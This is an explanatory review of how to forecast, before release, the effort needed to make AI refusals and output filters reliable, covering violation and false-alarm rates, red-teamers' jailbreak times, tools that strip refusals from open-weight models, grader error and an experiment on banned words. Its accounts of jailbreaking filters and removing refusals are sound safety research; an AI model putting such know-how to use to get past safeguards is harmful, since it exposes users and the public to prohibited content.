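# Predicting before deployment how hard a content filter will be to make reliable

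## Refusals, output filters and what makes them reliable

Companies that offer large language models to the public prohibit some kinds of output, such as working malware or instructions for making a biological weapon. They enforce this mainly by training the model to decline such requests and by running a separate program, called a filter or classifier, that checks the model's output and blocks text it classifies as prohibited. Neither safeguard works every time, and the effort needed to make them reliable varies widely by type of content.

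A developer would like to know before release where making a filter reliable will take a lot of effort, and can measure two rates by then. The unconstrained rate is the probability that the model produces the prohibited content when no instruction or safeguard forbids it. The constrained rate is the same probability once an instruction or further training forbids the content. The drop from the first rate to the second is the suppression. It is not yet known whether these measurements can be used to predict the effort required, and there is little direct evidence.

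### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released in September 2026, for a program that encrypts a stranger's files and demands a ransom. The model receives the request along with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the product. The model may decline, and its trained or instructed tendency to do so is the refusal layer. If it starts writing the program anyway, an output filter can still block the text before it reaches the user.

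Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a two-stage filter for cyberattacks. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained for this task, then decides whether to block the request, based partly on the probe's output. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets an answer.

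*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter that checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in small batches while the model is still writing it. The filter evaluates the prompt and answer together because some answers look harmless without the question. Anthropic also restricts who may use certain models and reviews traffic afterwards, but refusals and filters are the main safeguards during a conversation.

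### Where refusals come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability falls on "Paris". Because the draw is random, the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next, so a safeguard has a failure rate even on a single prompt.

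Developers train these models in two phases. The first teaches the model to predict text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse, which makes the opening words of a refusal more probable when a request looks prohibited. Developers often also make a helpful-only model, which they train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The base model and the helpful-only model are well suited to measuring an unconstrained rate, either by computing it from token probabilities or by counting over many samples.

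Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its production filters off, which shows roughly how well refusals work on their own. The test used harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no system prompt, 94.67% of the responses were harmless and 5.33% were violations (outputs that contain what the rule forbids). With the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's consumer product, violations fell to 0.47%. Few of the failures that Anthropic describes were plain compliance. On illegal drugs, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details, often while discouraging use. The graders were deliberately strict and counted many such answers as violations, so a looser reading of the rule would have given a lower rate.

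### What counts as reliable

Nobody has built a safeguard that never fails. When the UK government published the AI Security Institute's first survey of the field, it reported that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. A reliable safeguard therefore has to be defined as one whose violation rate stays below a stated level at a stated false alarm rate, which is the share of permitted outputs it blocks. The definition includes the false alarm rate because a filter that blocks everything has no violations.

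Adding the claude.ai system prompt to Fable 5.1 changed both its violation rate and its false alarm rate. The model refused 0% of a set of benign requests on sensitive subjects without a system prompt, and 0.34% with it. If a developer's standard were "under 1% violations at no more than 0.5% false alarms", the model would fail on violations without the prompt and pass with it. That result would cover only the test prompts, and a determined attacker writes different ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

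Developers usually compare filters by fixing either the false alarm rate or the miss rate and comparing the other. Cunningham and colleagues set the filters in their main comparison to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, then compared how hard they were to get past. On Anthropic's live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of conversations, while an earlier generation had refused 0.38%. These are shares of all traffic, but they are close to the false alarm rate if nearly all traffic is innocent.

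### Four measures of difficulty

Difficulty is the effort and the loss of permitted output needed to bring violations below the stated level. There are at least four ways to measure it, and they can give conflicting results.

The easiest method is to apply a fixed intervention and count the violations that remain. Adding the claude.ai system prompt reduced the violation rate from 5.33% to 0.47% for Fable 5.1, and from 3.66% to 1.46% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model. By this measure, Opus 5 was harder to fix, although it started with fewer violations. The comparison is loose because the wording of the system prompt may have differed between the two models, and both models had already learned to refuse, so neither starting rate is unconstrained. Still, it gives some reason not to assume that the model with more violations at the start will also have more at the end.

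A developer can also measure difficulty by the training data or computing power needed to reach a target. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that classifies content by reasoning from a written policy, without needing labelled examples of each category. The company found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples could still do better, and it suggested that a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. By this measure, a category that the policy-reading model already handles well would count as easy, and one that needs the labelled samples would count as hard. Computing power is a less reliable guide, because engineering can quickly change how much a filter needs even when the prohibited content is no easier to detect. The first filter that Cunningham and colleagues built to read prompt and answer together took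 about 50% more computing power to run than the previous generation. Their final system took less than a fortieth of the computing power of that filter and was also the most robust they tested.

For a filter alone, one can fix the miss rate, which is the share of prohibited outputs it lets through, and measure how much permitted text it blocks. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. Lowering that threshold catches more prohibited text but also blocks more permitted text, and this effect is larger when the two are more alike. They can be very similar in cybersecurity, where penetration testers are hired to imitate attacks on a client's systems to find the weak points. Anthropic uses what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway, and made it wider for Claude Fable 5 than for previous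 models. A category is harder to filter reliably if it needs a wider margin to reach the same miss rate.

Expert time is the measure with the most intuitive unit. Developers hire red-teamers, people who try to defeat the safeguards, and record how long they take to find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the protection. The most sought-after kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most of the prohibited questions in a domain. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in testing by the AI Security Institute, finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This thirtyfold difference probably reflects where companies had spent their effort more than the content itself, since Davies attributes the gains in safety to engineering investment, and the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

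Hours of red-teaming are also a noisy measure of difficulty. Against Anthropic's older filters, red-teamers found four attacks that answered every target question in substantial detail, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Against the filter that reads prompt and answer together, they found one, after 100 hours, but one attack is a very small sample. With a later two-stage version that needed less compute, they found serious vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate as before (0.00878 per thousand queries, against 0.00885) and in less time, at 33 hours on average. Yet no attack in the main test programme answered all the questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Whether the two-stage filter was easier or harder to defeat therefore depends on the measure. A forecast of difficulty has to specify its measure first, because otherwise any result could be counted as confirming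 it.

### The forecasting idea

In its simplest form the idea is that the more a model is inclined to say something, the harder it is to stop.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions with one obvious answer and told it not to use that answer. For example, the model had to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". Semantic pressure is Rana's term for how often the model gives the word when it is allowed to. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of samples where the pressure was below 0.2 and in 44% where it was 0.8 or higher. Rana concludes that developers should estimate the pressure before deployment and add safeguards where it is high.

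The measurements cover only one model, one-word answers and one kind of instruction, and Rana lists safety rules among the things still to test. Applying the idea to content filters requires two further assumptions, which the experiment doesn't support. The first is that what holds for a word with a handful of spellings also holds for weapon instructions, which can take endless forms. The second is that what holds for the model also holds for an output filter, which is a separate program that recognizes prohibited text. A model more inclined to produce such text sends the filter more of it, so more gets through at the same miss rate. But the miss rate itself may be unrelated to the model's inclinations, because a filter could easily detect something the model produces very readily.

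A model's propensities are also easy to confuse with its capabilities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency in how it behaves. A model may know how to guide someone through making a bioweapon and still not do it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, illustrates the difference with two older OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. Both scored between 70% and 75% on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge. When the researchers rewrote the test questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with under 15%.

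Those compliance figures are constrained rates, because the researchers only had access to the two models with their safeguards in place. The gap could therefore come entirely from how OpenAI trained each model to refuse, even if the two would have behaved identically without safeguards. Forecasting a filter's reliability requires the unconstrained rate, which usually only the developer can measure. General capability is a poor substitute for it. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability and its safety.

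### Why the forecast is worth having early

Building a good filter takes time, and the developer has to decide which categories get one as the release date approaches. In biology, Anthropic's capability tests indicated that Claude Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. That person is hard to tell apart from a legitimate researcher, since making a live vaccine, for instance, means growing the pathogen it protects against. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that Anthropic launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. Making the filter more precise first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

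Anthropic repaired the classifier afterwards. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new version misses more of the content it should catch. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

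With a forecast a few months sooner that biology would be slow to get right, Anthropic could have started on the classifier earlier or planned a narrower launch. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes strong extra safeguards in two areas, biology and cybersecurity. The two names refer to the same underlying model, released to the general public as Fable 5.2 and to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic justified the biology safeguards for Fable 5 by what the model could do and how much harm might follow. It gave no figure for how readily the model produced the content these safeguards block when nothing forbade it, so we can't tell from this case whether that measurement would have predicted the weeks of retraining.

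## Measuring what a model says when nothing forbids it

Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities can calculate the unconstrained rate of a single word without generating any answers. Rana does this by listing the ways the model could write the forbidden word, working out the probability of each, and adding them up:

P0 = Σ P(v) × P(end | v)

The sum runs over the spellings v. P(v) is the probability that the answer opens with that spelling. If the spelling takes several tokens, P(v) is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. P(end | v) is the probability that the word stops there, which happens when the next token doesn't begin with a letter or digit. "Paris." therefore counts, but "Parisian" doesn't. Rana tries the word in lower case, with an initial capital and in full capitals, each with and without a space before it, because the model treats these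 as different tokens.

Here is the calculation for "Paris" with invented numbers. It leaves out two spellings whose probability is close to zero.

| Spelling | P(v) | P(end given v) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.760 |
| "Paris" after a space | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.057 |
| "paris" | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.027 |
| "PARIS" | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Total (P0) | | | 0.854 |

The first version of Rana's paper got this sum wrong because it had no factor for the end of the word and treated "Paris", "Paris." and "Paris," as separate spellings. Every answer that opens with "Paris." also opens with "Paris", so the sum counted it twice. If the model follows "Paris" with a full stop 60% of the time and with a comma 10% of the time, the first row alone gives 0.80 + 0.48 + 0.08 = 1.36, which can't be a probability.

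Rana cut such totals off at 1, which hid the problem and erased real differences between questions. If the model punctuated its answers the same way, a question where "Paris" had a probability of only 0.60 would total 1.02 and also be recorded as 1. In the corrected version, each term stands for a different complete first word, and an answer can match at most one of them, so the sum can't exceed 1. Rana checked this for every prompt and compared the formula's results with how often the word appeared in sampled answers.

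The formula counts only answers that begin with the forbidden word, so "The capital is Paris" adds nothing to P0. This works for Rana's experiment, which asked for one-word answers, but not for ordinary conversation. The computed probabilities are also slightly noisy because the main run used low-precision arithmetic. When Rana ran the same prompt in different batches, the next-token probability typically changed by 0.003, but it changed by more than 0.04 for a tenth of the prompts and by 0.18 in the worst case. A difference of a few hundredths between two prompts is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

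### From one word to a kind of content

A list of spellings can't cover a category like "working ransomware". To estimate how often a model produces it, a developer writes a set of requests, samples several answers to each, and has a grader, usually another model, decide which answers are violations. The estimate is the share of answers that are violations, and it depends on the requests as well as the model.

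Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made an early large measurement of this kind, for toxic language, in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages and sampled 25 short continuations per opening from each of five models of the time. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, and recorded the worst score of each 25 and how often at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. GPT-3 produced at least one such continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the harmless ones.

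The 50% is easy to misread, because it is not the chance that a single continuation is toxic. If every harmless opening had the same chance p of a toxic continuation, then 1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.5, which gives p of about 2.7%. The openings surely differ, and in that case the average chance is higher than 2.7%, though the published figure doesn't settle by how much. A worst score also rises with the number of samples. With no opening text at all, every one of the five models passed a toxicity of 0.5 within 100 samples, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. Two worst-case figures are only comparable if they come from equally many samples. (Estimating outputs too rare to turn up in any affordable sample takes other methods.)

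### Grader errors and low rates

Gehman and colleagues compared the detector's ratings with their own. They agreed with it on 88% of a sample of 100 human-written documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, the kind of machine-written text it had to grade. They also noted that such detectors overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities.

Errors of this size matter much more when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are violations, and a grader catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. It flags 90 real violations and 198 harmless answers, so the measured rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true one. If half of the answers were violations, the measured rate would be 46%, which is close enough to 50% for most purposes.

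This distorts any comparison between an unconstrained and a constrained rate, since the constrained rate is usually the low one. A safeguard that cut violations from 50% to 1% would appear to have cut them from 46% to 2.88%. The measured suppression would fall only from 49 points to 43, but a fiftyfold reduction would look sixteenfold. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 200 could by itself account for the 0.47% violation rate that Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1 with the claude.ai system prompt.

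A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. In the example, subtracting the 2% false-flag rate from the 2.88% of answers flagged and dividing by 0.88 (the 90% catch rate minus the 2%) gives the true 1%. But a small error in the assumed rates can change the result a lot. A developer who believed the grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would get 2.1%, and one who believed 3% would get a negative number. Reading the 288 flagged answers by hand is safer and removes the false flags, but the 10 violations the grader missed remain undetected among the other 9,712 answers.

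### The same model without the instruction

Measuring an unconstrained rate also requires an unrestrained model, but the models that companies release are restrained from producing dangerous content. Researchers use four substitutes, and each can give a different rate for the same request.

The simplest way to measure what a model says when nothing forbids it is to delete the instruction and run the same model, as Rana did. The two prompts differ only in that sentence, so any difference in the rate comes from it. This is enough for "Paris", because no developer trains a model to avoid naming capitals.

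For ransomware, deleting the instruction leaves the refusal training in place, so that training still constrains Fable 5.1's violation rate without a system prompt. A company can also mistake a constrained rate for an unconstrained one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites cybersecurity tests that Meta described as running "without guardrails", in which the models still refused requests.

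### Base models, which sometimes refuse

Base models refuse harmful requests too, which makes them an imperfect source for an unconstrained rate. Researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B), which refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so they may have missed some refusals.

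It is disputed whether these were untouched base models. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Alibaba had used earlier Qwen models to write part of the data for Qwen2 and had mixed in examples of instructions and answers. Critics suspected it had done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Any model trained on web text written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may also have picked up refusals that people had pasted online.

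LLaMA 1 is harder to explain this way, because Meta collected its web text before that date, and it still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were different in kind, being short, blunt and often just claims that it didn't understand or didn't know how. Another older model, Pythia 12B, trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, though many of those refusals were again claims of incompetence.

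Contamination with chatbot text probably explains some of the refusals in newer models, but base models seem able to refuse without it. A base model writes a plausible continuation of a document, and when the document shows an assistant receiving a criminal request, a refusal is plausible. If this is why they refuse, a base model has no single unconstrained rate, because the rate depends on how the request is framed.

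Some researchers now train models for safety during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why, and adding the dialogues to the pretraining data.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that 9.89% of attacks on a jailbreak test succeeded against an ordinary base model. The rates were 2.92% and 1.01% for two base models with safety reflections built into their pretraining, before any later training. A developer who took the rate from either of those two models would be measuring the effect of a safeguard already added in pretraining.

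Base models are also worse at answering questions of any kind. They may repeat the request or drift off topic, and a grader that checks only for prohibited content scores this the same as a refusal. A low rate of prohibited content can therefore mean that the model tends to avoid such content, that it can't produce it, or just that an answer wasn't a likely continuation of the prompt.

### Helpful-only models

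A helpful-only model avoids most of these problems because it answers questions like an assistant. But developers can't always get one from an earlier stage of training. Bowen and colleagues point out that a company may train refusals together with everything else, in which case it has to build a helpful-only version specially for testing.

Helpful-only versions can still refuse some requests. For its biology tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered the final model's scores. The snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic had seen the same in the previous model and believes it didn't significantly affect the conclusions. It also suspects that some of the model's weaknesses, such as guessing yields and doses, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only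 version. The term "helpful-only" is also used loosely, since the Fable 5.1 card defines it as having no safeguards, whereas the Claude Opus 5.5 card refers to "reduced safety training".

A deeper difficulty for forecasting is that better training would make a helpful-only model's output less informative. Bowen and colleagues want a model without mitigations to comply fully with every request it is capable of fulfilling. The rate at which such a model produces prohibited content would depend only on its abilities. If it could write both ransomware and insults, it would score close to 100% on both, and a developer could not use the two rates to predict which will be harder to suppress. This follows from the definition, but nobody appears to have tested how far it holds for the imperfect helpful-only models that companies build.

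### Released models with their refusals removed

Outsiders rarely get access to a helpful-only model, but they can make something similar from an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published FAR.AI software that removes a model's refusals and tests the model before and after. They applied it to chat models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

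The team had a language model write 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and used another to judge whether the answers complied. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biology questions, though Llama-3.3-70B complied much more often. With refusals removed, the models complied with up to 95%.

Removing refusals hardly changed the models' accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, which rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. The team multiplied this accuracy by the compliance rate to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give, and called the difference between the estimates before and after removal the safety gap. A model that answers 80% of the test correctly and complies with 90% of dangerous requests scores 0.72. Most of the original models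 scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so the gap widened with model size as accuracy rose. The team acknowledges that the estimate may be too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than the harmless ones on the test.

The compliance rate after removal also depends on the method used to remove the refusals. Some methods made the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models, while another left quality almost unchanged, so copies of one model stripped by different methods can behave differently. A method that makes a model comply may also push it well past the state it was in before it learned to refuse. The measured rate is then closer to that of a helpful-only model than to any natural inclination.

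The toolkit works best on chat models and may need adapting for base models, as Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues note in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025). Both model families had fairly light safeguards, so the gap could be different for models designed to resist tampering.

For ranking categories by difficulty, a base model with no refusals added to its pretraining data looks like the least bad stand-in, because it is the only one that nobody has deliberately trained to refuse or comply. Its rate still may not predict how the model will behave after post-training.

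### Publishing results from before and after

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should publish safety test results from both before and after mitigation, because either set alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request in testing may still give expert help if someone jailbreaks it or steals its files. Compliance may also be harmless if the model's answers contain nothing useful.

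Their recommendations depend on whether the model has dangerous capabilities and how reliably it refuses. A model that lacks those capabilities and refuses reliably is probably safe to release, even with open weights. If it lacks them but refuses poorly, release may still be acceptable, but the company needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model. A dangerously capable model that refuses reliably can be offered through a restricted service, as long as the company protects the model's files. If it refuses poorly, the company shouldn't release it in any form until the safeguards improve.

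A survey of company disclosures in early 2025 found that few companies published test results from both before and after safety mitigations were applied. OpenAI published both for its o1 model. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only after mitigation, and Anthropic reported dangerous-capability results only from a "low-refusal" version, without saying how often that version refused. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, then still in draft, asked for a comparison of risk with and without mitigations.

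Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results before and after harmlessness training on the same task. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run a covert influence campaign on its own, and the fully trained version continued to refuse. The September card for Fable 5.1 states which version each test used. Anthropic also has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

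These results still don't supply the two rates that a forecast needs. In the Fable 5.1 card, the helpful-only results are mainly capability scores, such as how well the model plans the acquisition of a virus, while the violation rates on harmful requests come from the final model. One can't subtract a violation rate from a virology score, so the amount of suppression remains unknown.

Labels can also mislead. Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, even though the card describes it in one place as having "no safeguards". Refusals therefore limit its violation rate too.

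## Can the unconstrained rate predict when an instruction will fail?

The most direct test so far is Rana's experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana posted the paper in January 2026 and issued a correction in November that kept the main result but overturned much of the explanation for it.

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts, each with a one-word target, in five categories: idioms, facts, common sense, creative completions and deliberately unusual prompts. The idioms came from a public dataset ("A bird in the hand is worth two in the ...") and the facts from Wikidata. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the rest, partly so that the set would cover the whole range of unconstrained rates. For each prompt, Rana computed P0, added an instruction not to use the target word, and sampled 16 answers, for 40,000 in total.

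### The fitted curve

Violations become more common as P0 rises. Rana summarises the relationship with a logistic curve:

violation probability = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0)

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when x is 0, approaches 0 for large negative numbers and approaches 1 for large positive ones.

For a prompt with a P0 of 0.1, the number in the brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and σ(−2.674) is about 0.065, so the curve predicts a violation in about 6.5% of answers. With a P0 of 0.9, the number is −0.466 and the prediction is 38.6%. The predicted violation rate is therefore about six times as high for a word the model nearly always uses as for one it rarely uses.

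The slope is 2.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.53 to 3.01. Rana calculated the interval by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers. This is the right choice because 16 answers to one prompt tend to be similar, so they provide less information than 16 answers to different prompts.

Rana also sorted the prompts into five bands of P0, each 0.2 wide. The violation rates in the lowest and highest bands fit the curve. The rate was 5.4% in the lowest band, where the curve gives 5.0% to 8.3%, and 43.9% in the highest, where it gives 32.3% to 45.3%.

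The middle of the curve is probably based on much less data than the ends. In the first version, 2,109 of the 2,500 prompts fell into the two outer bands. The three bands between them had only 391 prompts, and their violation rates were almost identical, at 20.1%, 20.4% and 20.8%, which looks more like two steps than a smooth rise. The correction changed the P0 values and moved some prompts between bands, but the top band only shrank from 916 prompts to 903. A developer with a category at a P0 of 0.5 should trust the curve's prediction of 17% less than its predictions near either end.

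### Why a good curve predicts single prompts poorly

The curve fits the five band averages very well, accounting for 93% of the variation between them (R² = 0.93). But when Rana used it to predict single outcomes, the pseudo-R², a similar measure for yes-or-no outcomes, was only 0.165. A pseudo-R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than quoting the overall violation rate every time, and 1 means they are perfect.

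The two figures are compatible because averaging removes most of the variation between prompts. If 900 prompts have the same P0, but half always produce a violation and half never do, their average violation rate is 50%. A curve that passes through 50% fits that average exactly, but it can't predict whether a given prompt will produce a violation.

Something close to this happened in the top band, where P0 was at least 0.8. Rana checked the model's single most likely answer to each of the 903 prompts, and it broke the rule on 438 of them. Guessing every time that the model would obey would therefore have been right for 465 prompts, or 51%. The curve can't do better, because its predicted chance of a violation is only 45% even at a P0 of 1, so its best guess for every prompt in the set is that the model will obey.

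P0 is therefore much more useful for planning than for diagnosis. If a product receives 10,000 requests like those in the top band, the developer can expect roughly 4,400 violations and budget for an extra safeguard, but can't use P0 to identify which requests need it.

Once the developer has written the instruction, it is simpler to run the model with it and measure the constrained rate directly. This takes about as much work as running the model without the instruction, so P0 has an advantage only before anyone has written the rule or trained the model to follow it.

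### How far the ban lowers the word's probability

Suppression varied widely between prompts with similar P0. In the top band, where P0 is between 0.8 and 1, it averaged 0.90 when the model obeyed and 0.19 when it failed. The word's probability under the ban therefore averaged at most 0.10 when the model obeyed and at least 0.61 when it failed. Because the 43.9% violation rate averages over two very different sets of prompts, sampling a second answer to the same prompt would often give the same outcome.

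When Rana compared prompts of equal pressure across the whole range, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65). So the ban doesn't lower the probability by the same amount for every prompt.

Part of this gap follows from how Rana defines failure. A prompt counts as a failure when the forbidden word is still the most likely answer, so failures are prompts where the word's probability stayed high despite the ban.

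Suppose, for example, that every prompt has a P0 of 0.95, the ban leaves probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 is a failure. The probabilities would then average 0.75 for failures and 0.25 for successes, so the average suppression would be 0.20 for failures and 0.70 for successes. Sorting the prompts by outcome produces this gap of 0.50 even though nothing distinguishes them beforehand.

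The measured 0.19 for failures is about what this sorting would produce. The 0.90 for successes is more informative because it is well above what sorting would produce, and it shows that the ban removes the word almost completely when it works. Weak suppression can't be called the cause of the failures, since it is nearly the same thing as failure under this definition. An explanation has to come from a difference inside the model that exists before the answer appears.

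### Where successes and failures diverge inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from earlier words, including the instruction. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately, and many researchers think it stores associations, such as between France and Paris. Each part adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

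Rana used two standard methods to examine this process. The first, the logit lens, applies the final conversion after each layer to estimate what the model would output if it stopped there. The second, direct logit attribution, calculates how much each attention or feed-forward part raised or lowered the forbidden word's score, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum.

Both methods locate the difference between successes and failures in layers 22 to 27. In failures, the feed-forward networks there add more to the forbidden word's score, and attention takes less away. One reading is that attention carries the instruction and the feed-forward networks supply the habitual answer, so the model produces the word when the habitual answer is strong and the instruction's effect is weak. This fits the measurements, but attribution only shows where the contributions came from, not why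 attention took less away on one prompt than on another.

The attention result also changed direction between versions. In the first version, attention at layer 27 suppressed the word more strongly in failures (−0.132) than in successes (−0.048). In the corrected analysis of layers 22 to 27, attention suppressed the word less strongly in failures. The feed-forward result has the same direction in both versions and is probably more reliable.

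Rana used activation patching to test cause and effect. The researcher runs the model twice on the same question, once with the ban and once without, and saves the residual stream at every layer. During a new run with the ban, the researcher replaces the stream at one layer with the copy saved from the run without the ban. If the forbidden word comes back, that layer was carrying the ban's effect. The researcher can also do the reverse, putting the stream from the run with the ban into a run without it and checking whether the word disappears. Rana reports that the late layers carry the effect in both directions.

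Everything that influences the next word has to pass through the final layers, so a complete swap there must bring back the answer from the other run. But patching can also show where the effect first becomes strong.

The first version's patching figures look odd in this light. Swapping in the activations from the run without the ban raised the word's probability by at most 0.07, even though P0 was at least 0.8 on these prompts and the ban had reduced the average probability to well below that. Swaps in the early layers even made the word less likely. Much of the first version's account relied on a crossover at layer 23, which the corrected version no longer describes.

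If the outcome depends on how strongly the last few layers respond to the instruction, forecasting it requires a measurement taken with the instruction present. P0 is measured without the instruction, so it reflects the strength of the habit but contains no information about how well the model will apply the rule.

### Does naming the word make it more likely?

A ban has to mention what it forbids, and the mention could itself prompt the model to use the word, an effect Rana calls priming. The first version attributed 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) to priming and called explicit naming the main risk factor. The other 63 were "override" failures, in which the ban lowered the word's probability but not enough.

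The first version mostly used attention to identify priming. A failure counted as priming if the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the "do not", or if the instruction had raised the word's probability. In one example, the model had to complete the idiom "By the ..." without saying "book". It attended nearly three times as much to "book" as to the negation, and answered "book".

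The first version measured the attention pattern only in failures. When Rana also measured successes, the pattern appeared in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The model attends more to the forbidden word almost every time, perhaps just because that word carries more information than "do not". The original 87.5% was counted correctly, but the pattern doesn't distinguish failures from successes.

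Changes in probability distinguish failures from successes only moderately. The instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Some of this difference follows from the definition of failure, since a word that starts with a probability of 0.05 and ends up as the most likely answer must have become more probable. Rana indeed found that the ban had this effect in failures at low pressure. At a P0 of 0.98, the probability can hardly rise, so how often priming appears depends on the mix of prompts.

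In the other 73% of failures, the ban didn't raise the word's probability. Rana now describes most failures as suppression that never takes hold in the final layers. An example from the first version shows why the older classification had to be redone. For a prompt about Brazil's official currency, the first version reported that the ban lowered the probability of "Real" by 0.92 and left it at 0.82, which would require an impossible starting probability of 1.74.

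The correction also weakens the first version's main advice, which was to avoid naming the forbidden word and write, for instance, "do not mention any cities". Even if naming the word caused every failure in which the probability rose, leaving it out would prevent only about a quarter of all failures. A vaguer rule might also cause new failures, because the model would have to infer what it covers. Rana suggested such rewordings but didn't test them.

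### The White Bear study

The idea that a ban can backfire comes from psychology, where people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They concluded that models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it.

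Their 5,000 prompts each give a topic and a ban, such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." Each prompt is followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, which may be on the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or a repetition of what came before. The researchers then measured the probability that the next token would be the forbidden word. The effect, which they call rebound, was strongest after on-topic text and weakest after repetition.

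Rebound differs from a rise above P0. Mann and colleagues compared the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after the longest distracting texts, when they assumed the ban had worn off. But models often repeat words that have just appeared, whether or not those words were banned. A prompt that said "do mention sheep" would probably also make "sheep" more likely shortly afterwards than a thousand tokens later. The researchers built matching prompts without the ban and defined a score to compare the two, but their results for each model use the long-text baseline, so those results can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of having just written it.

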